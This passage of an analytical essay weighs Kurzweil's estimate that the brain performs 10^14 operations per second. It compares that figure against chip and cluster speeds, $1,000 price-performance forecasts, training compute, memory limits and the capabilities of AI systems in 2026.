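| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2020 | The voltage and spikes of every neuron | One deep network per neuron | 2 × 10^21 |
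| Carlsmith | 2020 | Any cognitive task the brain can perform | Four methods, mainly adding up signals | 10^15 more likely than not enough |
| Kurzweil | 2024 | The brain "at the level of neurons" | Refers to his earlier estimate | 10^14 |

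## Does 10^14 show that the hardware for human-level AI already exists?

In early 2024, an investor asked Kurzweil whether human-level AI was just a matter of scaling up neural networks. "I think we have the calculations," he replied in the interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. "We don't have the data." The first half of his answer depends on an argument that can be reconstructed like this:

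1. The brain performs about 10^14 operations per second.
2. With the right software, a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain could do whatever the brain does.
3. Existing computers perform more than 10^14 operations per second.
4. Therefore, the hardware for human-level AI already exists.

The third premise is easy to check. The second is the most doubtful, because creating "the right software" may itself take a great deal of hardware.

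### Chips, servers and clusters

A computer's speed depends on its numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulations usually need 64 bits, while AI programs often need only 16, 8 or even 4. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of an AI chip, so a reader who isn't told the precision can misjudge a chip's speed several-fold.

In a larger error, Kurzweil's 2024 book attributes the speed of a whole cluster to a single Google Cloud A3 virtual machine. Google's announcement, *Announcing A3 supercomputers with NVIDIA H100 GPUs, purpose-built for AI* (Kim and Kleban, 2023), gives up to 26 exaFLOPS (2.6 × 10^19 operations per second) for the A3 supercomputer at full scale. A virtual machine, the unit a customer rents, has eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Reaching 26 exaFLOPS takes 26,000 H100s, which Google pools from several facilities, according to DatacenterDynamics'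 *Google unveils A3 supercomputer VMs capable of scaling to 26000 Nvidia H100*.

That works out to 10^15 operations per second per chip, which matches the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. One virtual machine therefore performs about 8 × 10^15, and the book's figure is 3,250 times too high. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, made the same mistake by listing the 26 exaFLOPS among the virtual machine's features. Kurzweil uses the number to show how far computers have come since 1959, so the error doesn't affect his price chart, but it does affect comparisons with the brain. One virtual machine has the computing power of about 80 brains if a brain performs 10^14 operations per second, and about 80% of one brain if it performs 10^16.

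Newer chips are faster, though by less than one might think from some headline figures. The online list *Compute, Hardware & Quantization* gives 1.4 exaFLOPS for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, without stating the precision. That is Nvidia's rating for 4-bit numbers with a shortcut that skips zeros. On 16-bit numbers without the shortcut, the rack performs about an eighth as many operations, or 2.5 × 10^15 per second for each chip.

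Electrical power gives a rough estimate of the largest clusters' computing power. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, gave the power capacity of the computing equipment at Colossus 2 as 946 megawatts. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatts. At that efficiency, the site would have the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, or 7 × 10^20 operations per second. Newer chips are more efficient, so the real figure is probably higher.

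The table also includes Frontier, the fastest supercomputer of 2023, for which Kurzweil gives about 10^18.

| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second | Brains at 10^14 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 chip | 16-bit | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One GB200 chip | 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| One A3 virtual machine | 16-bit | 8 × 10^15 | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
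| One 72-chip GB200 rack | 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^17 | 1,800 | 180 | 18 |
| Frontier | 64-bit | 10^18 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A3 cluster at full scale | 16-bit | 2.6 × 10^19 | 260,000 | 26,000 | 2,600 |
| Colossus 2 (rough estimate) | 16-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 7 million | 700,000 | 70,000 |

All of these speeds except Frontier's are peak speeds, and large AI programs often achieve less than half of the peak. The third premise still holds for any of the three brain figures. Colossus 2 comes close even to 10^21, and Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the brain's requirement was higher than that.

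### The $1,000 forecast

The choice of brain estimate matters more for cheap hardware. In his 2005 Q&A, Kurzweil predicted that around $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020. In 2023, the best machine on his chart provided 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000. That is about 77 times less than he predicted, but slightly more than the lower brain estimate of 10^14.

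The forecast required very fast progress. Honigmann, who reviewed the 2024 book for The Spectator, gives 12 million computations per second per dollar for 2005. From there, reaching 10^16 for $1,000 by 2020 would have taken a doubling every nine months. In the Q&A, Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep shrinking, but it didn't. In the 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is a doubling every sixteen months.

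At that pace, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2031. Epoch AI measured slower growth in the performance per dollar of AI chips, about 49 percent a year, which would push the date to about 2034.

In the Q&A, Kurzweil also expected $1,000 of computing to be about a thousand times more powerful than a brain by 2030. If the sixteen-month doubling continues, that forecast will be too high even with the lower brain figure. $1,000 will buy about 5 × 10^15 operations per second that year, which equals 50 brains at 10^14 or half a brain at 10^16.

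The 130 billion figure is also somewhat uncertain. The last two points on Kurzweil's chart represent Google's TPUs, specialized AI chips that, as polymath07 points out, customers can lease but not own. Someone therefore had to convert a rental charge into a purchase price, using assumptions such as how long a chip stays in use.

The result also depends on precision. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prices the H100 at $30,603 and calculates 1.29 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 at 8 bits, which is close to Kurzweil's number. At 16 bits it is half as much, and both results include the shortcut that skips zeros. Without the shortcut, $1,000 worth of H100 performs about 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second at 8 bits and 3.2 × 10^13 at 16, which is below even Kurzweil's lower estimate. Kurzweil doesn't give a precision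 for his brain figure, so it is hard to say which of these results to compare with it.

With newer chips, it is fairly clear that $1,000 worth of hardware can perform 10^14 operations per second. Google's TPU v6e, the best value among the chips Epoch AI lists, works out at about 2.3 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000 at 16-bit precision and 4.5 × 10^14 at 8-bit. The old target of 10^16 is still 20 to 45 times higher.

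Adjusting for inflation narrows the shortfall a little. Kurzweil's chart uses 2023 dollars, and US consumer prices rose by more than half between 2005 and 2023. If he meant $1,000 in 2005 dollars, the shortfall in 2023 was a factor of about 50 instead of 77.

### If 10^14 is enough, why did AI take so long?

In the same Q&A, Kurzweil said that supercomputers were "already at 100 trillion" calculations per second. If that is all a brain needs, brain-scale hardware existed by 2005. Yet no program that year could hold a sensible conversation on an open topic or reliably describe a photograph, and GPT-4 came eighteen years later. Using 10^16 only moves the date to 2011, when Japan's K computer reached that speed, so the lower estimate leaves Kurzweil with a longer delay to explain.

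In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls arguing in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that about 10^14 calculations per second were needed "to begin to emulate human intelligence". The debate came a year after his column with the figure of 2 × 10^16, and it is a likelier source than his 2012 book for the "earlier estimate" he mentions in 2024. On this measure, a shortage of hardware could explain the absence of human-level AI in 1993, when the fastest supercomputers performed only about 10^11 calculations per second, but it could no longer do so by 2005.

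The argument's conclusion could still be true despite the delay, since hardware can exist for years before anyone knows how to use it. But the delay does show that we can't tell much about when human-level AI will arrive from when hardware passes the brain's speed. Kurzweil acknowledged in the 2005 book, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, that "the hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient." He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and thought researchers would have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he showed brain research was progressing quickly but never worked out whether it would be finished in time.

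Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought it would not be. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes his view that the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Today's language models are closest to the third. Engineers trained them on huge amounts of text without a working model of the brain, so much of the software progress took a different route from the one Kurzweil described in 2005.

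A better explanation for the delay is the price of hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves as fast as AI researchers get access to faster machines, and predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. In 2005, computers that could perform 10^14 operations per second were rare, expensive and used for other work. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, a single V100 chip provided about that speed for roughly $10,000, and thousands of researchers could experiment with one.

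Kurzweil makes a similar argument in the 2024 book. When he visited the neural-network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt in 1964, Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would overcome the weaknesses of his one-layer network. Rosenblatt died before he could test the idea. Kurzweil writes that AI researchers largely ignored neural networks until the mid-2010s, when computing had become cheap enough to make many-layered ones practical. The price-performance of computing improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

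This history supports the view that cheap computing drives AI progress, but it gives little reason to prefer 10^14 to 10^13 or 10^15. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months, it grows tenfold in only four or five years, and the history of AI isn't precise enough to show which of the three levels mattered.

### Training takes more hardware than running

A neural network becomes useful only after training, in which a program runs it on many examples and adjusts it after each batch. A developer therefore needs enough hardware to train a system as well as enough to run it, which Carlsmith regards as a more specific version of the software objection. In his example, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

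We can make a similar calculation for a person. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^23 operations by the age of thirty:

10^14 operations per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^23 operations

At 10^16 operations per second, a brain would perform about 10^25 operations in thirty years. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations and that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. On these estimates, GPT-4's training used about 200 times as many operations as thirty years of a brain at 10^14 per second, and about twice as many as a brain at 10^16. Grok 4's training used about 5,000 times as many as the slower brain and 50 times as many as the faster one.

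This explains much of what happened after 2005. A supercomputer running at 10^14 operations per second would have needed thirty years to perform 10^23 operations, and more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4. At peak speed, the full A3 cluster of 2023 could perform 10^23 operations in about an hour. A 2005 supercomputer may have been fast enough to run a capable AI system, but it was too slow to create one with today's methods.

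We can't infer which brain figure is right from the gap between a lifetime and a training run. GPT-4 needed far more than 10^23 operations and still couldn't do many things that a thirty-year-old can, which might mean that 10^14 is too low. But a person is born with a brain shaped by evolution, and the 10^23 figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed. People may also learn more from each example than current training methods do. This last possibility fits what Kurzweil told Bessemer Venture Partners, which was that existing algorithms couldn't handle the volume of data needed and that developers were working on more efficient ones.

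### Memory and data movement

Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and data movement, so he warns that his estimates can't show which actual computers could match a brain. He mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

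A smaller model has the same problem. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, the brain's connections take up 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing them all takes 1,250 chips. If the model handles 10^14 signals per second and reads one byte for each, it must read 100 terabytes per second, about 30 times what one H100 can read from its memory. At one operation per signal, the arithmetic needs only a tenth of a chip, so an estimate based on operations per second alone would understate the number of chips needed by a factor of more than 10,000.

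Waiting for faster chips won't close this gap. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the speed of AI chips doubles about every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth double about every four years.

A system that doesn't copy the brain synapse by synapse needs much less memory. Kurzweil told Bessemer Venture Partners that a few trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, should be enough for human-level AI. At one byte each, three trillion parameters fit on about 40 H100s. If he is right, hardware with enough memory already exists, but the smallest sufficient machine is a large server rather than a tenth of a chip.

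### Evidence from the AI systems of 2026

AI systems can now do a lot of work that used to require a skilled person. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete about half of a set of mostly software tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991.

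They are much less reliable at other work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

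To use these results as evidence about 10^14, we would need to know how many operations per second the systems use. The leading companies don't publish that, but we can roughly estimate the scale. A neural network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A model that uses a trillion parameters and writes 50 tokens per second performs about 10^14 operations per second. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need fewer operations, while a system that runs many copies at once needs more.

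A system that ran at 10^14 operations per second and could do everything a person can would show that this rate is enough for functional equivalence. Current systems support this only for the tasks they do well. Their failures could equally come from poor training or missing data, so they don't show that 10^14 is too low. Even complete success would not show how many operations the brain itself performs.
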